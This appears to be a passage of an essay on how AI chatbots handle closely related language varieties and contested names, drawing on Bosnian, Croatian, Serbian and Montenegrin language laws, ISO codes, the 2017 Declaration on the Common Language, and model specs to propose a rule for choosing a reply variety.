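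In Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia, the *Закон о заштити, очувању и употреби језика српског народа и ћириличког писма* (Government of Republika Srpska, 2022) accepts both ekavian and ijekavian, unlike the ekavian-only rule of the 1990s. Any organisation or company that uses Cyrillic in legal transactions must use the standard form of the alphabet or pay a fine of 1,000 to 5,000 convertible marks (about €500 to €2,600). The law does not require companies to use Cyrillic, but it allows tax relief for those that do. Inspectors could therefore fine a software firm for a contract in non-standard Cyrillic, but not for a chatbot that replies in Latin letters.

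Serbia's 2021 law on Cyrillic came from the same plan. The business magazine BIF reported that Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, had given the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik a draft for both parliaments to pass. The draft covered state and local bodies, public enterprises, schools, universities and companies with majority public ownership, but not privately owned language model developers.

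In October 2021, Republika Srpska's official gazette avoided choosing among Bosnia's three official languages by printing a law in all three (Službeni glasnik Republike Srpske, 2021). Where the Croatian version has *članka 80. stavak 1. točka 4.* ("Article 80, paragraph 1, point 4"), the Bosnian has *člana 80. stav 1. tačka 4.* The Serbian version of that line has the same words as the Bosnian, but in Cyrillic. Printing every version works for a gazette, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe wants it in one language.

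A former councillor in Patur, a town in the Indian state of Maharashtra, spent years trying to remove Urdu from the sign on the municipal building, where it stood below the Marathi. A 2022 state law made Marathi the language of local authorities, and that year the Supreme Court found that an earlier ruling in favour of the sign could no longer stand. In April 2025, however, the court held in *Mrs. Varshatai W/o. Sh. Sanjay Bagade Versus The State of Maharashtra* (Dhulia, 2025) that the law requires Marathi but does not forbid another language beside it.

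Dhulia also wrote that languages belong to the people of a community or region, not to religions. A developer could take this as a reason not to assume that a user with a Muslim name wants Urdu. But the ruling concerns one sign on one public building. Lexibal's *Urdu and Hindi Are One Language* made a much broader claim in its headline, but the case did not depend on whether they are one language, and India's constitution still lists them separately.

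So none of these laws, nor the ruling, specifies which variety a private company's chatbot must use in ordinary conversation. Grčević (2022) had already made a similar point in *Jezično planiranje i Zakon o hrvatskom jeziku*, that no present-day language law interferes with the language of private communication.

### Language councils and codifiers

Some language councils have little power even over the standard language, though they seem the obvious experts to consult. Croatia had no national language council when Grčević was writing. The 2024 bill created one with 15 members, mostly nominated by universities, the national academy and professional societies. It advises the government and monitors the law. Its listed tasks don't include choosing between rival spelling manuals, so it can't order anyone to write *podaci* rather than *podatci* ("data").

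The government of Republika Srpska appoints the seven members of its council for four years. At least two must come from the Belgrade-based Committee for Standardisation of the Serbian Language. Runić reports that most Serbian and Croatian linguists dispute the name "Bosnian", supposedly because it might displace Serbian and Croatian in Bosnia, and cites a 1998 document by the same committee. A Bosniak in Banja Luka would have good reason to doubt that such a council could decide impartially what a chatbot should call the language.

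Individual members of a language council can have strong views too. The Government of Republika Srpska's *Savjet za standardizaciju jezika* lists Milanka Babić as a council member. In *О идентитету српског језика*, Babić (2022) calls the former Yugoslav states around Serbia "same-language" states and complains that Serbian has a poor position in them. Babić is an expert on Serbian, but many Croats and Montenegrins would reject that description.

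Codifiers also change their minds. Senahid Halilović, a linguist in Sarajevo, published a Bosnian spelling manual in 1996 and another in 2018. According to Runić, in the first he aimed to reduce the number of alternative forms and took his examples from "Bosniak linguistic heritage". In the second, he insists on keeping double forms because they are a basic part of how people in Bosnia and Herzegovina use the language.

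A spelling checker built on the 1996 manual could therefore reject a form that the 2018 manual allows, so a developer who tells a model to follow "the Bosnian standard" would need to say which edition. Runić presents the difference between the two as a change of attitude towards the shared Serbo-Croatian heritage. Choosing the newer edition would also favour an attitude that Bosniaks who preferred the earlier aim may not share.

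### How Montenegrin got its code

Montenegro spent nine years getting a language code, which libraries and software companies use to identify a language. Its 2007 constitution named Montenegrin as the official language. For some years before the constitution, according to SCM's *Montenegrin Language*, a guide for library cataloguers, people had used the expression "mother tongue" to avoid naming the language. Cataloguers filed Montenegrin books under *srp*, the code for Serbian.

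In 2008 the National Library of Montenegro began preparing a request for a separate language code for Montenegrin. *Codification of the Montenegrin Language* recounts that the request went to the ISO 639-2 committee, based at the Library of Congress in Washington. ISO 639-2 is the part of the language code standard that libraries use. Montenegro's standards institute set up a committee to help with the request.

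Software engineers also discussed Montenegrin in 2010, on the mailing list of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the registry of language tags that web pages and programs use. Cowan (2010), in *Montenegrin*, suggested that if the committee refused a new code, it should at least record "Montenegrin" as an alternative name. Failing that, IANA could add the name to the registry's entry for Serbian. People could then find the name there, while software would still treat the language as Serbian.

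The National Library of Montenegro submitted its full documentation in September 2015, and the committee approved the code *cnr* for Montenegrin in December 2017. In March 2018, Adler (*svn commit*, 2018) added the code to a version of the FreeBSD operating system. The note on the change gives no linguistic argument, only a link to the Library of Congress's list of new codes. The National Library then requested and received separate numbers for Montenegrin in a classification system that libraries use to arrange books. Bosnian received its own numbers at the same time.

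Many people took the code as a ruling on the language's status. CdM's *Cirgic* reported that the dean of Montenegro's language faculty wanted to make 11 December Montenegrin Language Day. The Serbian tabloid Telegraf ran the story under the headline *Montenegrins no longer speak Serbian language!*, although people in Montenegro spoke the same way as before. Quartz's *The world has a brand-new language, and it’s a win for nationalists* also treated the decision as political recognition.

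### What a code asserts

A language code shows that a standards body has accepted the need for a separate label. It lets a library find its Montenegrin books and a program offer a Montenegrin menu. It does not specify a dictionary or show how much the variety differs from its neighbours. Nor does it show what most people in the country call their language. In Montenegro's 2011 census, more people named Serbian than Montenegrin as their language.

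The ISO code settles little for linguists. Glottolog's *Montenegrin Standard* gives the code *cnr* but places Montenegrin several levels down within a single language called Serbian-Croatian-Bosnian. This is consistent because ISO provides labels for catalogues and software, while Glottolog classifies varieties by descent.

ISO withdrew *sh*, the two-letter code for Serbo-Croatian, in 2000 because the separate languages had their own codes. Serbo-Croatian remained in the three-letter list as the macrolanguage *hbs*, and the IANA registry kept *sh* valid so that older documents would still work. The people who maintain the registry can't freely change the code's status. Ewell (2010), in *Montenegrin*, reminded the mailing list that the "macrolanguage" label must follow ISO 639 strictly, whatever members thought of Serbo-Croatian.

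The engineers therefore defer to ISO, and ISO's committee acts largely on requests from national institutions. In its explanation of the 2024 bill, the Government of Croatia cites the codes *hr* and *hrv* as evidence that ISO recognises Croatian as an independent language. But Croatia's national library and standards body had themselves asked in 2008 for *hrv* to become the only code for Croatian books. The code is good evidence that Croatian institutions wanted a separate label and got one, but weak evidence of anything more, because none of those involved claims to have measured the difference between Croatian and Serbian.

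Locale data, which programs use for such things as date formats and language names, involves further decisions. The Unicode Consortium, whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, maintains the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), the source of much of this data. CLDR has mapped *sh* to Serbian in Latin letters and *cnr* to *sr_ME*, Serbian as used in Montenegro, to which it gives the English name "Montenegrin". A phone that follows these rules can display "Montenegrin" while treating the language as a form of Serbian. This is close to what Cowan suggested in 2010, although the committee has since approved a separate code.

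### One label for Persian and Dari

Engineers can also settle such a question while trying to solve a different problem. Persian is an official language of both Iran and Afghanistan, and the Afghan state calls its variety Dari. ISO 639-3 assigns *pes* to the Iranian variety, *prs* to Dari, and the macrolanguage code *fas* to both together. When Fedorova and colleagues built OpenLID-v3, a language classifier, they merged the *pes* and *prs* labels into *fas*.

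They merged the two Persian labels for a technical reason, which was that earlier tests had shown that the software often confused them. At the same time they merged Bambara and Dyula, two West African languages, and there they also cited research showing that speakers of the two languages understand each other. They gave no such reason for Persian. Their ethics section warns that the demand for models that write standard language could lead to the loss of text in less common varieties, but it does not mention the merged labels.

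The merger makes sense as engineering, because a label that is often wrong is of little use. But developers can no longer use OpenLID-v3 to measure how much Dari a collection contains, or to select Dari text to train an Afghan chatbot. Iran has about twice as many people as Afghanistan and far more websites, so text under the joint label is likely to be mostly Iranian. A model trained on it could well answer Afghans in Iranian Persian, as ChatGPT answered Malaysians in Indonesian.

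Not every Afghan would object to the joint label. Many call their language Farsi, as Iranians do, and some resent "Dari" as a name the state adopted in the 1960s to set them apart from Iran. Others see Dari as the proper name of their national language. The joint label in OpenLID-v3 favors one side of this argument, although the developers were only trying to reduce errors.

Fedorova and colleagues kept Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian apart, even though their classifier confuses those badly too. They may have applied the same rule throughout, since they decided on mergers using clean translated text, where the three languages could be easier to tell apart than on Twitter. In that case, whether a country's language kept its own label depended partly on which test the engineers happened to use. With little effort, they could have added a sentence or two to the documentation explaining who might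 object to each merger.

### Wikipedia's separate editions

Wikipedia has let a joint language and separate ones exist side by side, so people could start writing without anyone first deciding whether there was one language or four. Runić recounts that the Serbo-Croatian edition began in 2002, followed by a Bosnian edition later that year and Serbian and Croatian ones in 2003. The Serbo-Croatian edition is written in Latin letters, and a converter lets readers see it in Cyrillic.

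The editors of each Wikipedia edition set its spelling and script, but a committee of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, has to approve any new edition. The committee normally expects a language to have an ISO code, but a code isn't enough. Runić found no Montenegrin edition more than seven years after the language's code, *cnr*, came into use.

These decisions affect software beyond Wikipedia. Fedorova and colleagues added recent Wikipedia text to the training data for some of OpenLID-v3's languages, and many other developers use Wikipedia editions as ready-made labelled text. A variety without an edition lacks that source. But an edition's conventions are those of its most active volunteers, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a vote by all speakers.

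### Speakers who reject the official norm

Speakers have the most direct claim, since it is their language. They decide what they write in private and how they answer a census. But they don't agree with each other, and a state's norm can be wrong for a large part of its own population. If the 2011 census is still a guide, a chatbot that told every user located in Montenegro that they spoke Montenegrin would contradict more people than it agreed with.

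Croatia's Serbs are a smaller minority with legal rights. The 2024 bill leaves Croatia's existing law on minority languages in force, so official Serbian and official Croatian can both be correct in the same town. People can't always use such rights in practice. According to MDWiki's *Law on Use of Languages and Scripts of National Minorities*, the United Nations Human Rights Committee urged Croatia in 2015 to ensure that minorities could use their language and alphabet, particularly Serbian Cyrillic in Vukovar. A developer who set every Croatian account to standard Croatian would give Serbs there less choice than Croatian law does.

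States also make claims about speech beyond their borders. The Croatian bill classifies the speech of some Croats abroad, including the Bunjevac dialects, as Croatian. Some of the Bunjevci, a Catholic community in northern Serbia, consider themselves Croats, but others consider themselves a separate people, and Croatian legislators can't decide that for them. Official norms also can't represent the views of people who reject the division into national languages altogether, such as the signatories of the 2017 Declaration on the Common Language.

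The Indian court took a practical approach to a similar disagreement. Bar and Bench's *Urdu born in India cannot be tied to any religion* reports the court's view that if people in Patur are familiar with Urdu, nobody should object to seeing it on the sign as well as Marathi. This did not require the councillor to like Urdu or Urdu readers to win an argument about its status. Accommodating both sides is easier with a chatbot than with a sign, because a chatbot can answer each person separately.

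### Which claims are convincing?

A parliament's democratic mandate is a good reason to let it choose the language of its own laws and offices, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the language of a model's reply in a private chat. A Bosniak in Sarajevo, for example, has no vote in Croatian elections. Croatia's bill also does not cover private communication, so a developer who enforced standard Croatian in every chat would be stricter than the bill.

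Expertise is limited in a different way. The experts who codify a standard language know best what it contains, and a developer who ignored them would soon produce bad Croatian or Malay. But a linguist who knows that standard Croatian has *tisuća* still doesn't know whether a particular user in Sarajevo wants it.

Self-determination works well for individuals. Someone who asks for Montenegrin should get Montenegrin, even if a classifier or a neighbouring country's language academy doesn't recognise the name. It works less well for groups, because someone must first decide who belongs to the group and who speaks for it. A user's choice also doesn't bind anyone else. A pupil can ask for *hiljada* in a Croatian essay, but the teacher can still mark it wrong.

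The case for using the same language codes in every product is good and mostly practical. Someone can set a phone to Croatian once and expect the keyboard, the browser and the chatbot to use it. But one questionable decision, such as treating Montenegrin (*cnr*) as a kind of Serbian, can then reach every program that relies on the same data.

The arguments therefore favour different people for different decisions:

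| Decision | Best claim to decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which variety and name to use with one person | That person | Does not change what a school or court accepts |
| Which forms belong to a standard | Its codifiers | Editions and manuals differ |
| The language of official documents | The state or local authority | Only on its own territory, and subject to minority rights |
| The tag on a file or dataset | ISO and the IANA registry | Says nothing about linguistic distance |
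| The default when nothing indicates a variety | The developer | Needs a public explanation |

The last row gives developers a good deal of power, and it would be better if someone else could share it. But a model has to write something when a user asks it to spell out 1000, and no parliament or academy has authority over everyone who might make that request. The developer can't hand the decision to ISO either, because *srp* and *hrv* are equally valid codes.

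### National AI programmes

Governments can gain more influence by funding their own models. Smith and colleagues cite BharatGen and the wider IndiaAI strategy, which aim to support many Indian languages. They accept that such programmes can weaken the dominance of English, but argue that the programmes move the centre of the linguistic hierarchy, because officials then decide which languages get priority and which varieties count as standard.

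The Portuguese results fit this description fairly well. AMALIA, the model built for Portugal, wrote European Portuguese by default but followed requests for Brazilian Portuguese less well than any other model tested. It changed the default without making the two standards equal. That is still an improvement for people in Portugal, and Brazilians have many other models to choose from. The argument is more worrying for groups that have no state to build them a model.

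The Croatian bill calls for a national plan that includes language technology, with digital collections of Croatian text and machine translation. It also describes Croatia's three dialect groups as equal, although the standard is based on only one of them. If the plan funds only text in the standard, speakers of Kajkavian, one of the other two groups, will be no better off. If it also funds dialect recordings and texts, it could reduce the language hierarchy within Croatia as well as abroad.

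A national programme also requires agreement within the state on what its language is. Runić reports that Bosnia has no state strategy for language technology in Bosnian, partly because language is so sensitive a subject there. Leaving the decision to governments would therefore probably widen the gap in resources between Croatian and Bosnian.

Governments can also ask existing developers for help. Nomoto notes that Iceland worked with OpenAI to improve GPT's Icelandic. Malaysia's problem is different, because ChatGPT could already write good Malay. Nomoto suggests that Malaysia, perhaps together with Brunei and Singapore, ask OpenAI and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, to represent Malay on equal terms with other official languages. They could only ask, since they control neither organisation.

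### A public list of separate languages

Nomoto also calls for a list of languages that software must treat separately. If Malay and Indonesian were both on it, a developer could no longer treat one as the standard and the other as a dialect. Google Translate and Bing already have such lists, but Nomoto points out that the companies don't always explain why they include some languages and leave out others, so people speculate about the companies' attitudes.

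Runić found that Windows had full language packs for Croatian and for Serbian in both alphabets, but none for Bosnian or Montenegrin. A smaller pack covered Serbian in Cyrillic as used in Bosnia. Expected sales may be the only reason for these choices. But a Bosniak who finds a version for Serbs in Bosnia and no full version in Bosnian may suspect a worse motive, and cannot check without an explanation.

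Publishing a product's language list would give people something definite to object to, though it wouldn't settle what belongs on the list. Each entry could state the language's name, its scripts, the dictionary or manual the product follows, and the reason for including it. Merged labels such as Persian and Dari should appear too. An entry would commit the developer to providing a service, not to a linguistic claim, so a developer could list Montenegrin and still agree with Glottolog about its ancestry.

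Supporting each listed language costs money. If a company lists Montenegrin but its model returns ordinary Belgrade Serbian, Montenegrin is supported in name only, and some users would prefer that the company left it off the list. A list would not have been enough to solve Nomoto's original problem either. ChatGPT could already recognise Malay prompts but still answered most of them in Indonesian, so a developer would also have to check that prompts in a listed language get replies in that language.

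## What should a model say when asked whether they are one language?

A model can write good Croatian without taking a position on whether Croatian is a separate language. When someone asks for a recipe in Croatian, the model writes *žlica* for "spoon", and both sides of the dispute would agree that the word is right. But people also ask directly whether Serbian and Croatian are the same language, or whether Bosnian is a real one. A model should answer in the variety and script the user has chosen, but that choice shouldn't affect what it tells them about a language's status or name.

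### The case for one language

On 30 March 2017, more than 200 writers, linguists and other public figures published the Declaration on the Common Language. *The Declaration on the Common Language* (Bugarski, 2020) gives the full text in English. Ranko Bugarski, a Belgrade linguist, advised on the drafting and was among the first to sign, so the accompanying commentary is a defence rather than a neutral account.

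The signatories say that people in Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia share one "polycentric" (pluricentric) standard language, of the same type as German, English or Arabic. They note that all four standards are based on Shtokavian dialects and have much in common, and that their speakers understand each other. They don't think that having four names makes the standards separate languages. But they also say that the four standards have equal status, that each nation may codify its own, and that people may call the language whatever they wish.

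The Croatian linguist Snježana Kordić had made the case at greater length in *Jezik i nacionalizam* ("Language and Nationalism"), a 2010 book that inspired the project behind the Declaration. Kordić argues that nations and languages don't have to match. Austrians have their own state and dictionary, but they speak German. Four nations with four dictionaries could therefore share a language, and Kordić thinks these four do, because their standard varieties are as close as those of other pluricentric languages.

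The Declaration was also a campaign, and one of the organisers hoped to "actively influence" nationalist language practices, according to CGO's *Report from the press conference on the publication of Joint Language Declaration*. The signatories objected to separate classes for children and to needless "translation" in courts and offices. Milekic (2017), in *Post-Yugoslav ‘Common Language’ Declaration Challenges Nationalism*, illustrated the second complaint with a Bosnian cigarette packet. The warning "Smoking kills" has the same wording in every language on the packet, though the Serbian version is in Cyrillic.

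The linguistic claim and the campaign don't have to go together. Someone could believe that Croatian is a separate language and still want Bosniak and Croat children in the same classroom.

### The replies

Bugarski reports that the fastest and fiercest attacks came from Croatia. The Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts (HAZU) made a public statement about the declaration on the "so-called common language", according to its summary of its work in 2017 (HAZU 2019).

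In its *Izjava Hrvatske akademije znanosti i umjetnosti o položaju hrvatskoga jezika* (2005), the Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts (HAZU) accepts that Croatian is closely related to Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, and that their speakers largely understand each other. It still considers Croatian a separate language because its standard took shape independently, by the eighteenth century at the latest, and because using it expresses membership of Croatian culture. A footnote makes the analogy that a chemist would find the same maple in a violin and a *gusle*, a Balkan folk fiddle, though they are clearly different instruments.

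The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that shared dialects are enough to make the standards one language. It is weaker against the rest of the signatories' case, that the finished standards are alike too. A Croatian can already read a Belgrade newspaper, whereas a violinist would have to learn to play the *gusle*.

The Academy also argues from vocabulary. In Croatian, *čas* and *trenutak* both mean "moment" and can be used interchangeably, but in standard Serbian, according to the Academy, *čas* means "hour". It concludes that each standard is its own system, not a variant of the other. But the same reasoning would make British and American English separate languages. To "table" a proposal means to put it up for discussion in British English and to postpone it in American English, yet hardly anyone thinks that Britons and Americans speak different languages. The difference is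 that both call their language English, while many Croatians don't accept that they share a language with Serbs. The Academy's case therefore depends mostly on how speakers see their language.

The Academy goes too far in claiming that nobody can write a text of several sentences that is both Croatian and Serbian, especially on a cultural subject. These three sentences are correct in both: *Sutra idem u grad. Moja sestra radi u školi. Kupila je novu knjigu.* ("Tomorrow I'm going into town. My sister works in a school. She has bought a new book.")

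Serbian institutions have their own version of the one-language view. In June 2022, representatives of Serbian studies departments in Serbia, Republika Srpska and Montenegro, together with the committee that standardises Serbian, adopted a declaration on the borders of the Serbian language. HAZU's *Odgovor na “Deklaraciju o granicama srpskog jezika”* (2022) quotes it at length. The departments say that the four standards are a single language, but that only Serbian has "primary status" and Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are variants of it. The 2017 signatories had ruled this out by giving all four equal status.

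HAZU answers that even people who think they are all one language have no reason to rank Serbian above the others. It adds that the departments name "belonging" as one test of what a language is but leave it out when they count the languages. It also notes that Serbian and Bosnian law recognise Croatian as a separate standard language. A model would therefore be wrong to tell users that "Serbia regards Croatian as Serbian", since that was the view of an academic conference and conflicts with Serbian law.

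In *Izjava Odbora za normu hrvatskoga standardnog jezika Hrvatske akademije znanosti i umjetnosti* (2021), the Croatian academy HAZU asked Croatia's government to make recognition of Croatian a condition of Serbia's entry into the European Union. HAZU and the cultural society Matica hrvatska then accused Serbia of continued "linguistic and cultural aggression" in the title of a joint statement, *Nastavak srpske jezične i kulturne agresije na Hrvatsku, hrvatski jezik i književnost* (2023). If a model answers only "Yes, they are one language", a Croatian could easily take it to mean that Croatian is a kind of Serbian.

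Christian Voß, a German scholar of Slavic languages, had made a similar complaint about the 2017 Declaration, calling it close to Serbian nationalist positions. Bugarski replies by quoting the clause on equal status beside a 1998 Serbian pamphlet that calls standard Croatian "the Zagreb variety of the Serbian language". Bugarski is clearly right about what the Declaration contains, but people who hear the phrase "common language" may not think of that clause.

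Officials in Bosnia, Montenegro and Serbia said little or nothing about the Declaration, though some academic institutions and individuals objected to it. A Bosniak critic, Bulić, titled a response "Really, what do we call our common language?" But Senahid Halilović, who wrote the Bosnian spelling manuals, signed the Declaration. Montenegro's National Library kept seeking a separate language code for Montenegrin and got it that December.

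People who consider Hindi and Urdu one language point to their shared grammar and everyday vocabulary, while those who consider them two point to their separate scripts, literatures and formal vocabularies. Some supporters of Hindi call Urdu a style of Hindi, which many Urdu speakers resent for much the same reason that Croatians resent hearing their language called a variant of Serbian. A model should also mention that Hindi and Urdu differ most in formal language.

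### Bosnian or "Bosniak"?

Bosniaks generally call their language *bosanski* ("Bosnian"), after the country. Many Serbian and Croatian linguists prefer *bošnjački* ("Bosniak"), after the people, saying that "Bosnian" could displace Serbian and Croatian in Bosnia. Linguists who study Bosnian reject *bošnjački*, which many speakers find insulting. Runić says theth term was ruled unconstitutional in 1997. The Croatian Academy's 2005 statement uses both names, with *bosanski* in brackets after *bošnjački*.

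Croatians once made the best argument for the name *bosanski* ("Bosnian"). In 1967, when Yugoslavia officially treated Croatian and Serbian as one language, Serbo-Croatian, the *Deklaracija o nazivu i položaju hrvatskog književnog jezika* ("Declaration on the Name and Position of the Croatian Literary Language") defended every people's "inalienable right" to call its language by its own name, even if the whole language also belonged to another people. The 2017 *Deklaracija o zajedničkom jeziku* ("Declaration on the Common Language") disagrees with it about the number of languages but also lets users choose the name.

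By that principle, a model should write "Bosnian" in English and *bosanski* in BCMS. This doesn't oblige a Serb or a Croat in Sarajevo to call their own language Bosnian. If someone asks what *bošnjački* is, the model should explain that it is another name for Bosnian, say who uses it, and mention that many speakers dislike the name.

In September 2024, Runić put this question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. When asked in Cyrillic, it treated *bosanski* and *bošnjački* as equal terms. When asked in Latin script, it said that "Bosniak language" is an informal synonym for Bosnian, that people mostly use it for political or identity-related reasons, and that formal and academic writing generally uses "Bosnian". The second answer was better, but it didn't mention that "Bosniak language" can offend.

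Runić suspects that Wikipedia is part of the cause, because its Serbian and Croatian editions both title their article on the language *bošnjački*. That could explain the Cyrillic answer. It explains less well why the Latin-script answer differed, because the Croatian edition is in Latin script, although the Bosnian edition may have counteracted its influence. Runić also found fewer feminine job titles in Cyrillic answers about figures from Serbian history and art, and many Serbian linguists oppose such forms. Both observations fit the idea that the model learned different habits from text in each script.

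But Runić tried only a few prompts on one model, which much newer ones have replaced, and quotes only the Latin answer. ChatGPT's replies also vary each time, as Runić acknowledges, so some of the contrast could be due to chance.

### What a good answer contains

A question about a language's status usually mixes claims that call for different treatment:

| Claim | How to give it |
|---|---|
| Serbian and Croatian speakers understand each other | As a fact |
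| Croatian is an official language of the European Union | As a legal status, naming the body that grants it |
| Croatian is a separate language | As the view of the Croatian Academy and many speakers |
| The four standards are one language | As the view of many linguists and the 2017 signatories |
| "My mother tongue is Montenegrin" | As what that person calls it, with no correction |

Suppose someone asks in English, "Are Serbian and Croatian the same language?" A model could answer:

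The Serbian and Croatian standards both come from Shtokavian dialects. Their grammar is very similar, and their speakers understand each other easily. For those reasons, many linguists count them as one language with several equal standards, often called Serbo-Croatian. But Serbian is official in Serbia and Croatian in Croatia, and the Croatian Academy of Sciences and Arts considers Croatian a separate language, partly because its standard developed independently. Many speakers also regard their language as separate. Others, including thousands who signed a declaration on the subject in 2017, say they speak one language under different names.

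The answer starts with facts that both sides accept, though these need careful wording. The 2017 signatories speak of a "common" dialect base and the Academy of "close" dialects, but both could agree that the standards come from Shtokavian dialects. The answer then gives the linguists' reasons as well as their conclusion, so that the reader can judge whether the reasons are enough. The word "equal" makes clear that the linguists don't mean Croatian is a variant of Serbian.

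The next sentence names the Academy instead of saying "Croatians believe" because some Croatians, including Kordić, disagree with the Academy. "Many speakers" is deliberately vague. The Declaration had over 9,000 signatures by January 2019, some from abroad, and the four standards have about 17 million speakers, but a petition that anyone can sign doesn't show what share of them agree. The answer doesn't call either standard a "variant" because the Academy rejects that word, and it keeps the two names in the user's order. It leaves out Bosnian and Montenegrin because the user didn't ask about them.

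If the user wants a shorter answer, the model can say that they are one language by structure and mutual understanding, and two by official status and the view of many speakers.

### Does a balanced answer avoid the question?

Someone who agrees with Kordić might object that linguists have already answered this question, and that a model shouldn't treat a national academy's view as equal to their findings. The objection is right about answers that say only that the topic is sensitive and opinions differ, because they withhold facts that nobody seriously disputes. It is also right about practical questions. If a traveller who has learned Serbian asks whether they can use it in Zagreb, the model should say yes, perhaps with a warning about a few words, and leave out the dispute.

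But the Academy doesn't deny the findings. It accepted in 2005 that the standards are closely related and mutually intelligible, so the remaining disagreement is about whether recognition by speakers should help decide what counts as a language, which more measurement wouldn't settle. In 2022 the Academy added that sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, is a branch of linguistics, so a test based on speakers' identity is a linguistic test too. However, it had conceded in 2005 that existing linguistic theory, including sociolinguistics, could not express the separateness of Croatian well, which weakens its case. A model could reasonably mention this concession to a user who wants to go into the arguments.

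A Croatian might make the opposite objection, with some justification, that "many linguists" lends one side the authority of science. N1's *Noam Chomsky signs Declaration on the Common Language* (2018) reports that Chomsky, probably the world's best-known linguist, signed and saw nothing to add. Chomsky is famous for a theory of grammar, not for work on Balkan standard languages, so his signature adds more publicity than evidence. The Academy's committee on standard Croatian also includes linguists, including its chairman, Ranko Matasović.

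Leaving the linguists out would be worse, though. The user would then hear only from governments, academies and petitioners, and wouldn't learn why anybody thinks two official languages might be one. Giving reasons instead of famous names reduces the problem. Whichever view comes first still has an advantage, and no arrangement can avoid that entirely.

### The same answer in every variety

A model should give the same facts and attributed views whether it is asked in Croatian, in Serbian Cyrillic or in English. If it told Croatians that their language was separate and Serbs that the two were one language, each group would hear what it probably expected and learn nothing about the other's view. Two colleagues in Sarajevo who compared their answers would also have good reason to distrust both.

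Models don't achieve this consistency automatically. *ChatGPT o hrvatskome jeziku* describes a 2023 test in which Mihaljević asked the free version of ChatGPT, in Croatian, to list Croatian dictionaries of computing. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't search the internet. When asked in English to answer in Croatian, it listed five dictionaries but attributed most of them to publishers that had never published them. This is a single example from an old model, but the question wasn't political, so an inconsistent answer about a language's status isn't necessarily a sign of political bias.

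Some parts of the answer should change with the language of the question. A Croatian reply should use Croatian words, and a question in Cyrillic should get a reply in Cyrillic. A user in Zagreb probably doesn't need to be told that Croatian is official in Croatia, so the model could explain the Academy's reasons or Kordić's instead.

Translation can also change the meaning by accident. In English, "variety" can be neutral, but the Academy rejects its obvious BCMS translation, *varijanta*, while the 2017 signatories use it. A Croatian version of the answer should therefore use *varijanta* only when it reports the signatories' view, and *standard* elsewhere.

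## How could the norm be written into a model's instructions?

A developer can try to stop a model from answering Malay questions in Indonesian by writing down which variety it should use and when. Several AI developers already publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

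### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's own system rules, instructions from "developers" (companies that build products on OpenAI's models), and requests from users. Anthropic calls these companies "operators", which avoids confusion with the company that trains the model.

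Guidelines have the least authority. They apply by default, but even a hint in the context can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and this overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing.

A default variety belongs at this level. If the default is Serbian, one clearly Croatian message should be enough to override it. If the default were set one level up, among OpenAI's user-level defaults, the user would have to object explicitly.

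OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style depends more on users' preferences. Both changes fit well with having the model match the user's language variety.

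Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. One of its examples, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), is that Claude shouldn't write code in a different programming language from the one a developer requested. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't write a Serbian letter for a Croatian who asked for a Croatian one and has to sign it, even if the Serbian one would serve its purpose.

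OpenAI's February 2025 post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". This guidance is useful when someone asks whether Serbian and Croatian are one language, but less useful when someone asks the model to spell out 1000, because *hiljada* and *tisuća* are both ordinary words and neither promotes an agenda. A model can't choose a neutral word, but it can apply the same rule for choosing to everyone.

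None of these provisions settles which of two close varieties a model should write, so a developer would need a more specific rule, and the model might not follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* contains a similar warning about Claude.

### An order of precedence

The rule could be as short as this:

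1. Write in the variety and script the user asks for.
2. If that leaves anything open, match the user's own messages.
3. If the messages leave anything open, follow the user's settings, then the operator's.
4. If the choice is still open, use the published default or ask one short question.

Each step decides only what the earlier steps left open. If someone asks for Serbian and writes *mlijeko* ("milk") in Latin letters, the model should reply in Serbian, as requested, and take the spelling and script from the message. It should therefore write *mlijeko*, although a model that went only by the word "Serbian" might well write *млеко*.

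An explicit request comes first because it leaves the least to guess. How long the request lasts can still be unclear. "Answer in Croatian" probably applies to the whole conversation, while "Translate this into Croatian" applies to one text. Users may also name a variety without asking for a reply in it. A Malaysian who asks in Malay for the Indonesian word for "car" wants the word *mobil*, explained in Malay.

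The user's messages come second because they show what this person is writing now, and matching them requires no effort from the user. But only the user's own words should count. Suppose a Croatian pastes in a Serbian contract and asks *Što znači ova točka?* ("What does this clause mean?"). The reply should be in Croatian, even though the contract may contain hundreds of Serbian markers and the question only two Croatian ones, *što* and *točka*. OpenAI already gives quoted text and the model's own earlier messages no authority as instructions. A developer should also not count them as evidence of the user's variety. Otherwise, one wrong reply in Serbian could lead the model to write the next one in Serbian.

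Settings rank below messages because they may be out of date or belong to someone else, as on a shared family tablet. But a Pakistani user might select "Urdu script" for replies and still type in Latin letters because it is faster, and following the messages would then defeat the purpose of the setting. The developer should therefore distinguish the menu language from a setting that specifically controls replies. A reply setting is a standing request, so it belongs at step 1 until the user asks for something else.

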